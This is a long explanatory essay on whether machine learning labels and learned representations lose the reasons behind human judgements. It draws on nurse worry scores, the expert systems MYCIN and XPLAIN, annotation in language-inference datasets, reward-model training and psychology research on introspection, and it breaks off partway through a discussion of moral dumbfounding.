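# Do learned representations lose the reasons behind human judgements?

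## What is a reason for a judgement, and what is a learned feature?

Machine learning is the building of computer programs that derive their rules from examples. Very often the examples are human judgements, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, a lender's credit decision, or a reader's preference for one chatbot answer over another. To use a judgement this way, someone has to record it as a number or a category, which leaves out much of what the person had in mind. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about what then happens to the grounds for the judgement. Their dispute is hard to follow partly because "reason", "explanation" and "feature" each have several meanings.

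### A nurse's 4

An experienced nurse might look at a patient and say that he looks unwell, and the hospital might record this as a 4 on a five-point scale. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) used such a scale, asking nurses on two medical and two surgical units to give every patient a "Worry Factor" from 0 to 4. A 0 or 1 meant that the nurse did not think the patient was deteriorating, while 2, 3 and 4 meant increasing worry or certainty that the patient was. Nurses also recorded the patient's study number, their own years of experience, the date and time, whether they had called a clinician and whether one came, but none of these entries explained why they were worried.

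The number alone was informative. A score of 4 had a likelihood ratio of 40.4 for a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, so it occurred about forty times as often before a transfer as it did otherwise. Nurses may have contributed to this association themselves, since they called a clinician in 98% of the cases where the score rose to 4 during a shift, and a call can lead to a transfer.

"Looks unwell", with the 4 that records it, is the verdict: the conclusion, without what supports it. What supports it is a set of facts about the patient. Say that he is breathing faster than he was an hour ago and has begun to pick at his sheets. What moved the nurse may be something else again. Perhaps she saw the restless hands, missed the breathing, and took his face for grey when the ward lighting was to blame. And if a doctor asks, she will offer a rationale, which could differ from all of this: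 she has since counted his breaths, she knows that doctors act on numbers, and so she mentions the breathing. That last step is not far-fetched. Romero-Brufau and colleagues cite reviews which concluded that intuition plays a significant part in how nurses detect deterioration, and that vital signs then serve to validate the feeling. (How often people's stated reasons are the ones that moved them is an empirical matter, and the evidence is not flattering.)

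Researchers have tried to list what lies behind such worry. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found 37 signs and symptoms and grouped them under ten indicators. It also found that nurses frequently describe worry before any vital sign has changed. The studies it reviewed were all retrospective, so hindsight may have made the nurses' accounts neater. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* describes a Dutch scoring form that turns a similar list into nine items: breathing, circulation, rigors, mentation, agitation, pain, unexpected trajectory, the patient's feelings, and the nurse's subjective observations, which can include anything the other eight miss.

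### Reasons that favour, reasons that move, reasons that explain

Philosophers distinguish similar senses of the everyday word "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses T. M. Scanlon's definition of a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A motivating reason is the consideration someone actually acted on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the action, even if it didn't favour the action and wasn't part of anyone's thinking.

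The encyclopedia's example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, and the same fact may also motivate her. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the identical tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The normative reason for the tax still exists, but it isn't what motivates her. Someone who has only the record "tax introduced" cannot tell which motive was behind it.

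The kinds of reason are completely distinct in Othello's case. He kills Desdemona for her infidelity, but she has been faithful, so the consideration that moves him is false and nothing favours the killing. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains it. The same is true of the nurse who was fooled by the lighting. Her reason for giving a 4 was greyness, but there was no greyness, so the explanation has to cite her belief that there was.

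The encyclopedia mostly discusses reasons for action, whereas a verdict is an assessment. But it argues that the relation of favouring ought to be the same for both. For example, a coming election is a reason to register to vote and a reason to fear that things will get worse. *stage setting*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, similarly extends explanatory reasons to attitudes. A religious upbringing may be the reason why someone believes in God, and it explains the belief without being evidence for it. Likewise, if the nurse lost a patient last week, that may explain why she gives 4s freely this week, but it has no bearing on how ill this man is.

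Philosophers tend to hold that normative reasons are facts, and a fact can support a verdict before anybody knows it. Suppose the laboratory has a blood result it has not yet sent to the ward. The result supports the 4, though the nurse cannot have based her judgement on it. Some philosophers reply that only what is within a person's view bears on what she ought to do. Others use all the facts to decide what would be right, but only her beliefs to decide whether she was reasonable. On either account, a hospital database could contain a better reason for the 4 than the nurse had, without containing the reason she used.

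### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, use different terms. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed work in philosophy and psychology that the field could use. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The answer normally refers to causes, and usually to a contrast as well (why a 4 rather than a 2?). He takes two further definitions from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification is an account of why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision was made.

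"She was at the end of a double shift and scored everybody high" explains the nurse's score of 4 but doesn't justify it. "He is confused, and his breathing rate has doubled since noon" would justify the score even if she had picked it at random. In philosophers' terms, a justification has to rest on normative reasons, while an explanation can cite whatever caused the judgement.

"Justification" is also used loosely for an explanation that merely persuades. Miller remarks that if a system's purpose is to win a user's trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may serve better than the true cause. Such an explanation can persuade a doctor to accept a bad score, but a justification in the strict sense has to show that the output is correct or right to accept.

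Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, recall that the expert systems of the late twentieth century reasoned by explicit rules. Showing a user which rules had fired explained the conclusion, and often also let her decide whether to accept it, so the same output served as explanation and justification. They argue that this is no longer true of machine learning, because a accurate account of the arithmetic inside a model doesn't help a doctor decide whether to believe the result. They proposed adding a short text in ordinary language that sets out which evidence counted for a prediction, which counted against it, and which usual evidence was missing. In an experiment, these texts helped people judge whether predictions were accurate. However, the evidence was drawn from the model's own weights, so in practice the justifications relied heavily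 on explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, are more sceptical about what such material can establish. They argue that an account of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy or acceptable.

### Labels, features and representations

What is there inside a model to explain? In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021), two philosophers writing for non-specialists, invent a credit-scoring program called SmartCredit. It gives an applicant, Lucie, a score of 550 out of 1,000, and her bank turns her down.

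Lucie's application reaches the program as a list of about 100,000 numbers. One is the number of her Twitter followers, and others give her income and payment history. These are input features, quantities that somebody supplies to the model. The program is a neural network with ten layers of 128 units each. Every unit takes numbers from the layer before, weights them, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on, until the network outputs a single number.

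The weights come from training. The programmers had millions of old cases, each with a person's history and the score that a human credit assessor had given. That score, called the label, is the target. The network produces its own score for a case, and the training program measures how far it is from the assessor's and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The assessor may have given a score on excellent grounds or out of a grudge, but the program calculates the error from the two scores alone.

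The units pass numbers to one another as the network turns Lucie's inputs into her 550. This internal activity is the model's representation of her. A learned feature is a pattern in that activity that formed during training without anyone supplying it. For instance, if a group of units had come to respond strongly to applicants with unsteady incomes, that pattern would be a learned feature. When Lucie points at one number in the middle of the network, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness, the bank answers that the number means nothing by itself.

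An older view in philosophy, associated with Donald Davidson, held that motivating reasons are mental states. On that view, one might look for a model's reasons among its internal states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as now a minority position. One argument against it is that when Othello deliberates, he thinks about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs, so his reason is what his beliefs are about. If that is correct, a pattern of activity in a model can at most represent a reason, and someone would have to establish what the pattern represents before saying that it does.

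Engineers train chatbots using the scores of a reward model, which is itself trained on human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. "Better" plays the same role here as 550 did for the credit assessor. Some reward models are generative, which means that they write a critique before giving a verdict. They therefore produce a rationale as well as a score, but the rationale may not match the grounds of the people who compared the answers.

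### Two ways into the machine

A model can use the nurse's 4 as an input or as a label to predict. Suppose a hospital wants a worry score for every patient at four in the morning without asking a nurse. It could train a model on patients' charts with nurses' past scores as labels, as the bank did with its assessors. The model then succeeds by agreeing with whichever nurse was on duty, including the one who misread the lighting. When Romero-Brufau and colleagues had a second, senior nurse score 611 patient-shifts, the two nurses gave the same score 70% of the time, although they agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating at all. If a nurse went by restless hands, which no chart mentions, the model can match her score only through something in the chart that tends to accompany them.

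A nurse's worry score can also be used as an input feature. Early-warning scores estimate a patient's risk from pulse, breathing and other measurements, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that a numerical worry score would be easy to add to the calculation. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that hospitals increasingly use nurse worry as a trigger for calling help or as a component of the scores. When worry is an input, the label is an event, such as a transfer to intensive care. The model doesn't need to reproduce the nurse's reasons, because she assesses the patient and the model learns only how much weight to give a worry score of 4. An accurate explanation of a high risk score might then be "the nurse gave a 4", and a doctor who wanted the reasons would have to ask the nurse. She might struggle to give them. Byrne, Massey and colleagues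 (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that what it means to worry is not always clear, even though early-warning tools often include it.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The claim that learned representations lose the reasons behind human judgements can mean that the data omit the reasons, that the trained model lacks them, or that interpretability cannot supply them. None of these implies the others, though people treat them as if they did.

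The Worry Factor form omits the nurse's reasons, but a model trained to predict her 4s from charts might still come to depend on breathing and confusion, which she went by, because nothing else in the chart predicts her scores as well. Researchers who looked inside the model might find learned features for both, and a doctor might recognise them as good grounds for concern. In that case, the form would still have omitted her reasons, but the other two claims would be false. Only experiments can show how often training works out this well.

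Now suppose that the hospital files the full Dutch checklist with every score, and that the nurses fill it in honestly, so the data contain their reasons. The model could still fail to learn those reasons and instead predict a 4 from a newly ordered urgent blood test. An urgent test is decent evidence that a patient is in trouble, so a researcher who uses interpretability to find this shortcut would give the doctor some reason to accept the 4, even if no nurse ever judged by it.

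Finally, suppose the checklist is in the data and the model relies on it for the right items. A perfect analysis would show how much laboured breathing and agitation each raised the score. Whether these signs warrant a 4 is a question about patients, and a sceptic will say that the answer has to come from medicine, not from studying the network. If so, interpretability cannot justify the score, even if the model has kept all of the nurse's reasons. The sceptic's view is disputed.

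## What is lost when a judgement becomes a label, a score or a rule?

The complaint that records omit the reasons for a judgement is older than machine learning. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It used if-then rules that doctors had helped to write, and it could display every rule it applied. Biran and McKeown credit expert systems of this kind with explaining and justifying their conclusions at the same time. But in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey found that MYCIN's rules explained its conclusions much better than they justified them.

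### The tetracycline rule

Clancey wanted to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," had bothered him for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in 1975 about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

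The reason is that a child's growing bones take up the drug through a chemical binding called chelation, and the permanent teeth then come through discoloured. Patients don't want black teeth, so the doctor should choose another drug. MYCIN stored only the advice not to give the drug to children, without the steps that explain it. When MYCIN asked for information, a user could type WHY to see the rule that needed it and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again brought up the next rule in the line, but repeating it never produced the explanation about teeth.

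A doctor who knows that the rule against giving young children tetracycline is there to protect their teeth can judge when to break it. If a six-year-old has an infection that may kill her and tetracycline would stop it, saving her life matters more than preventing discoloured teeth. If the rule were instead there because the drug damaged children's hearts, its wording would be the same, but breaking it could be disastrous. Someone who knows only the wording can't tell which reason is behind the rule, so she must either always obey it or risk doing serious harm by breaking it.

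Something similar happened with doxycycline, a related drug. Since 1970 every antibiotic of the tetracycline class, including doxycycline, has carried a warning against use in children under 8. But doxycycline binds less readily to calcium than the others, and it is the best treatment for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that kills more than a fifth of untreated patients. In a 2012 survey described by CDC, the American public health agency, 80% of clinicians correctly chose doxycycline for suspected cases in people over 8, but only 35% did so for younger children. Researchers then reviewed the records of more than 250 children, and dentists examined the children's teeth without knowing which of them had taken the drug. They found no difference in colour, staining or enamel, according to CDC's *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases*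 (2015). Children under 10 made up about 6% of cases but 22% of deaths, and the agency thinks doctors' hesitation may have contributed.

These doctors knew about the tooth staining, but the class-wide warning left out the chemistry behind it, which would have given them reason to doubt that the warning applied to the newer drug.

MYCIN's rules also had subtler gaps. The rule that links alcoholism to certain kinds of bacterial meningitis requires the patient to be over 17. The age clause is there to screen out children, because the rule's writers assumed that children are not alcoholics. Age is not evidence about the bacteria here, but the clause looks exactly like the medical clauses around it. Each conclusion also came with a certainty factor, such as 0.4 for *E. coli*, which generally combined how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A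 0.4 might stand for a fairly likely infection or for an unlikely one that would be dangerous to miss.

The notation is not responsible for all of the loss, because some of the reasons had dropped out before anybody wrote a rule. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or took so long to produce a rationale that they clearly hadn't been reasoning that way all along. The intermediate steps in the reasoning hardly vary from patient to patient, so an expert doesn't need to go through them.

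By 1993 Clancey had also come to see a justification as a "design rationale", an account of what was wrong with the previous version given how people had been using it. He no longer thought of it as an objective record of why a rule is correct. The idea of a design rationale fits the age limit, which is a compromise that depends on what other drugs are available. It fits the chemistry less well, because doxycycline binds calcium weakly regardless of anyone's purposes.

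### XPLAIN keeps its working

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares an expert system to a cook with a recipe. The cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for, and a program can give good advice without containing the reasoning behind its rules. His example was a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. If a patient's blood calcium was high, the old version set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. When a user asked for an explanation, it printed that it had set the factor to 0.75.

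In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows wanted more than this. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmers had needed such knowledge to write the code, but the code could run without it.

His remedy was to have a second program write the adviser and record how it had done so. He gave this program a domain model and a set of domain principles. The model held medical facts, for example that high calcium makes it more likely that some part of the heart other than its natural pacemaker will start setting the beat, and that digitalis does the same. The principles held methods. One was, roughly, to check for any finding that promotes the same dangerous change as a raised level of the drug, and to lower the dose if that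 finding is present. The program searched the model for such findings, found high calcium and low potassium, wrote a dosage check for each, and stored the facts it had matched. When a user later asked why the adviser needed a potassium reading, XPLAIN turned the stored facts into a short causal account ending in the lower dose.

XPLAIN's explanation is a justification in the strict sense, since the facts it printed count in favour of lowering the dose. Those facts also shaped the code, which avoided the risk of programmers changing the code and forgetting to update a separately written explanation. But somebody first had to state the medical knowledge explicitly. When the program needed a numerical weight, XPLAIN prompted the developer for one, so a number could still enter without any reasoning attached. The method also can't be used when there are only verdicts that nobody derived from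 written principles.

### What each step of annotation discards

Machine learning usually starts from such a pile. In natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, people read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Suppose the first sentence is "A man in a wet coat is waiting for a bus" and the second is "It has been raining".

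Three annotators look at this invented pair. Ada answers "yes" because she thinks that wet coats nearly always mean rain. Ben thinks so too, but he answers "probably" because a passing car might have splashed the man. Cleo notices only that the first sentence doesn't mention the weather, so she answers "can't tell". Their verdicts don't record these reasons or show whether they were good. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites research which found that judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences to juveniles after the state university's football team had unexpectedly lost. A table of those sentences wouldn't show which months a judge had added because of football.

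The annotation form then offers three categories. Ada ticks "entailment", while Ben and Cleo both tick "neutral", so the form drops the difference between "probably" and "can't tell". The people who assemble the dataset take a majority vote and store only "neutral", which discards Ada's answer and the fact that anyone disagreed.

Finally, the training program compares the stored label, "neutral", with the model's output. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the stored label. If the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.6, "entailment" 0.3 and "contradiction" 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training reduces the loss by raising the model's score for "neutral" and lowering the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities. It therefore lowers the score for "entailment" three times as much as the score for "contradiction", even though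 a third of the annotators chose "entailment" and none chose "contradiction".

Keeping the votes would fix part of this. If the target were two-thirds "neutral" and one-third "entailment", training would raise both of those scores slightly and lower only "contradiction". But Ben and Cleo would still count as two identical votes. The difference between them was lost when they ticked the box, and it can't be recovered from the ticks alone.

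### The same label for different reasons

People like Ben and Cleo turn up in real datasets. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) presents LiveNLI, a dataset in which at least ten people labelled each of 122 sentence pairs and explained their choice. (In an earlier dataset, e-SNLI, annotators had to explain a majority label that was already in place.) The 1,415 explanations show that people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons.

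*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), which analyses LiveNLI, counts 16 pairs of sentences out of 122 (13%) in which annotators chose the same label for different reasons. In one pair, about planes, some annotators doubted whether a view mentioned in the text was true, while others accepted the view but doubted that planes alone would be enough. Both groups chose "neutral". In another pair, annotators disagreed about whether the two sentences described the same event, yet both groups chose "contradiction". The count includes only differences that the researchers' categories could capture, so there may have been more.

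Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap directly in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*. They sorted rationales from LiveNLI and a second dataset, VariErr, into eight types of reasoning, such as noting that something is not mentioned or drawing on world knowledge. Then they compared sets of four annotators who had labelled the same pair. The table gives the average agreement on reasoning type, with a maximum of 1.

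| How the four annotators labelled the pair | VariErr | LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three against one | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Two against two | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Three different labels | 0.50 | 0.54 |

In VariErr, annotators who agreed on the label were noticeably more likely to reason alike. But in LiveNLI, four annotators who all chose the same label reasoned only slightly more alike than four who split evenly. Annotators can also give the same reason for different labels. For example, two may both observe that the first sentence doesn't mention something, and one concludes "neutral" while the other concludes "contradiction".

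Some of the variation could come from how people write. On pairs that both had labelled, one LiveNLI annotator appealed to inferences from world knowledge in 54% of rationales and another in 16%, which might reflect different writing habits as much as different reasons. Sorting rationales into types is not perfectly reliable either, although a second coder agreed well with the first (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On the other hand, the eight types are coarse, and two rationales of the same type can cite quite different facts. All of these studies also compare rationales, which may not give the annotators' actual reasons for their judgements.

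### Counting the missing bits

Information theory can measure the loss. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A yes/no label therefore carries at most one bit, and less if one answer is more likely than the other.

Suppose that a lender goes by one of eight considerations, all equally likely as far as an outsider knows. Four of them would lead her to refuse this application and four to accept it. Identifying the one she used takes three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. She refuses. That rules out four considerations and supplies one bit. The other four remain (low income, say, or missed payments, or a short credit history, or a suspicious document), and since each of them would have produced the same refusal, the label cannot help to choose among them. Two bits are still missing. In general, with R for the reason, V for a yes/no verdict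 and H for uncertainty in bits:

H(R given V) ≥ H(R) − 1

A label loses less information when some reasons are more likely than others, as is usually the case. If 85% of refusals in cases like this one come from missed payments and 5% from each of the other three reasons, the remaining uncertainty about the reason is about 0.85 bits. An outsider who always guessed "missed payments" would usually be right.

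A finer scale helps less than its capacity suggests. On a scale from 0 to 4, a nurse's 4 for restlessness is indistinguishable from a 4 for laboured breathing, even though the score can carry up to log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits, enough in principle to distinguish four reasons.

Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, but a thousand decisions by the same lender could carry up to a thousand. If her possible reasons would lead to different verdicts on some of those applications, the pattern of her decisions might reveal which reason she uses. If two reasons would lead to the same verdict on every application in the data, the verdicts can't show which one she uses. Even where the verdicts would differ, experiments are needed to find out whether models recover the reason.

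### Two annotators, one gradient

Reward models learn from comparisons between answers, and for these it is possible to show exactly what reaches the model. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns every answer a positive strength and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at A's share of their combined strength. A reward model's score r can be negative, so take the strength to be exp(r), which is always positive. Then:

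P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores, d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−d)] = σ(d)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When an annotator has picked A, the loss is −ln σ(d). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses this form. The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the answers equally and 0.13 if it already scores A two points higher.

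Training adjusts the model's weights against the gradient, which records how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The slope of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the slope of −ln σ(d) is −(1 − σ(d)). Writing ∇r for the way a score changes with the weights, the chain rule gives:

gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) × [∇r(A) − ∇r(B)]

The training program computes the gradient from the prompt, the two answers, the current weights and the fact that the annotator picked A. The annotator's reason is not an input, so the gradient is the same whether they picked A because it was accurate or because it was long.

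Suppose a toy model's score is one weight times accuracy plus another weight times length. Both weights start at zero, and A exceeds B by one unit on each measure. The scores are equal, so σ(d) is 0.5, and a training step of size 0.1 raises each weight by 0.05. The update is the same whether the annotator chose A only for its accuracy or only for its length, so half of the credit for the choice goes to something the annotator ignored. A comparison between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one would distinguish the two annotators, because they would choose different answers.

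Pooling annotators' labels also hides whether they disagree with each other or are each unsure. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the average gradient reaches zero when σ(d) = q, or d = ln[q / (1 − q)]. A two-to-one majority therefore gives a gap of d = 0.69. The gap is the same whether every annotator finds the choice hard and would pick A two times in three, or two-thirds of them are firmly for A and the rest firmly against it.

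Oprea and Bâra describe annotators as weighing helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, which the dataset reduces to a single choice. They trained ten language models as reward models on a public set of such choices from the AI company Anthropic. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of the ten reached 0.74. They then added four measurements of each answer: its length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. The best result rose to 0.84. The labels hadn't changed, and the measurements came from text the models already had, so the answers already contained some of the relevant information, but the choices alone had not been enough to make the models use it. The result does not show that the annotators went by length or toxicity, since a measurement can predict a choice without being the reason for it.

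### When the pooled verdict contradicts the pooled reasons

Averaging over people can do more than lose their reasons: it can produce a verdict that conflicts with the majority's views on those reasons. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable only if there was a valid contract and he did what it forbade.

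| | Was the contract valid? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But a majority holds that the contract was valid, a majority holds that the defendant did what the contract forbade, and a majority holds that he is not liable. If an annotation team collected all three answers and took the majority answer in each column, its dataset would contain the bottom row, a combination that no judge believes and that the law rules out.

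The team could avoid the visible contradiction by collecting only each judge's final verdict. The label would then be "not liable", but the majority would have no shared reason for it. Judge 2 thinks the defendant kept to a valid contract, while Judge 3 thinks he didn't keep to it but that it was never valid. Two of the three judges reject each of these grounds. The team could instead take a majority vote on each premise and deduce the verdict from the results, which would make the defendant liable even though two of the three judges think he isn't. Courts and annotation teams have to choose between these methods, and readers can't tell which one they chose from a dataset that stores only the outcome.

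How often this happens depends on how the judges' opinions are correlated. If each of the three answered both factual questions by tossing a coin, the conflict would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of cases. Real judges look at the same evidence and tend to agree more often than they would by chance. But a verdict such as "helpful and harmless" may depend on many conditions, and more conditions give the pooled answers more ways to conflict. Asking annotators for their reasons as well as their labels would reveal these conflicts but would not settle how to pool the answers.

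### What a bare judgement can still add

So far the judgement has been the thing to predict, but it can also be an input, as with the nurse whose worry score goes into an early-warning system. Alur and colleagues devised a statistical test for whether a judgement recorded without its reasons adds information that the rest of the record lacks.

A statistical test can check whether an expert, such as a doctor, draws on useful information that the records lack. If she doesn't, her decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same recorded facts. The researcher pairs patients whose records are the same or nearly so, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions. Repeating this many times shows how often the scrambled decisions match the outcomes as well as the real ones did. If they rarely do, the doctor was picking up something that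 the records lack.

Suppose a doctor sees ten pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical records. The doctor admits one patient from each pair and sends the other home, and in every pair only the admitted patient turns out to need the hospital. Tossing a coin for each pair would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

Comparing the doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's would not show whether the doctor uses information the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is X plus U plus some noise. The algorithm sees only X but uses its exact value. The expert sees both X and U, but she notices only whether each is above or below zero, and her judgements also contain random error. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, even though only her judgements contain any information about U.

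They found this pattern in a hospital system's emergency department, among patients with acute bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score calculated from nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients. But the test gave strong evidence that those decisions contained information the score did not.

However, the comparison used only the nine inputs, so the doctors may have been relying on other information in the chart. Real pairs are also rarely identical, and the test's guarantee against a false alarm weakens as the pairs become less alike. Finally, the mathematical set-up assumes that the outcome depends on the patient and on chance, but not on the doctor's decision. If admission led to treatments that then counted as proof of need, the doctors' own decisions would have produced some of their apparent expertise, much as a worried nurse's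 call can bring about the transfer that her score predicts.

Even a clear positive result doesn't identify U. The doctors may have noticed pallor, heard something in conversation, or responded to a sign they could not name. A hospital could add the column "admitted" to its model and get better predictions without finding out which. Its staff would then be like someone who knows the wording of the tetracycline rule but not the reason for it. If the doctors had relied on pallor, the column would lose much of its value once the department began assessing patients by telephone, and nobody could work that out from the column.

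## Do people judge for the reasons they give?

Some argue that collecting annotators' reasons would waste time and money, because people judge by intuition and think up reasons only when asked. On this view, those reasons had no part in producing the verdict, so a label without them omits nothing that guided the judgement. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds the best-known view of this kind, calls moral reasoning "usually a post hoc construction, generated after a judgment has been reached" in a passage quoted in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019). The doctors who followed MYCIN's rules but couldn't justify them seem to fit his description.

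Psychologists have spent about fifty years testing whether the reasons people give for their judgements are the ones that led to them. A separate question is whether a reason is worth recording even if it influenced nobody's judgement. The argument depends on favourable answers to both questions.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a classic experiment presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

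Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean-moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Word pairs like this one doubled how often students gave the intended answer (here, "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and claimed that these had made them dislike him. But those traits were essentially the same in both versions, so it was their dislike of him that had made the traits seem irritating.

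Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their reactions by reporting what would plausibly cause them, without looking inward at all. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 152 students read an upsetting passage from a novel. Some read a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Including the description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the effects that the readers reported. If that is how rationales usually arise, an annotation team that collects them will mostly learn what anybody would have guessed.

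These results are weaker evidence against people's stated reasons than they look. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They also concede that a cue can have an effect without being the main cause. If 20% of students named Tide with the cue and 10% would have named it anyway, about half of those who named it didn't need the cue, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may have been the real reason. The stockings are also an odd test, because the pairs were identical and any reason that cited better quality was bound to be wrong. An annotator who compares an accurate answer with an inaccurate one has a real difference to go by.

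*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, arguing that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair and liked the last one best, without knowing why it felt best. This defence may succeed, but it does not much help someone who wants to know what a label is based on, which is partly a question about causes.

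### Reasons for choosing a face they had rejected

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they usually couldn't show that a particular person's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to show this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the face they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it.

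Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Counting those who said later that they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26%, and the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect, and that participants had not simply been afraid to say that something odd was going on. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the face they had not chosen had, as if someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked her dark hair. The researchers call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited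 but nobody had turned into a research programme.

Choice blindness shows how poorly people keep track of a choice between two strangers' faces, but it leaves open whether they had reasons when they chose. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their result, that people invent their ordinary explanations too. This doesn't follow, because invented explanations can pass for real ones even if most explanations are real. Some participants also gave explanations that fitted only the face they had originally picked, for instance praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. In those cases a trace of the original reason had survived the swap.

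### Julie and Mark

Moral judgements are a harder test, because people usually think they have reasons for them. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports a study in which about thirty American students considered a story about Julie and Mark, college-age siblings who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. An interviewer argued against the reasons students gave for condemning them. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% to 32%, and the other 68% still condemned it. Many people who hear the story end up saying that they can't explain why they condemn it, which Haidt and his colleagues call moral dumbfounding.

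Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the interviewer had got the students to drop their reasons without refuting them. They ran a similar interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. Fifteen of the 21 agreed with a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21, when asked, said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. Most of those whose answers conflicted explained later that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

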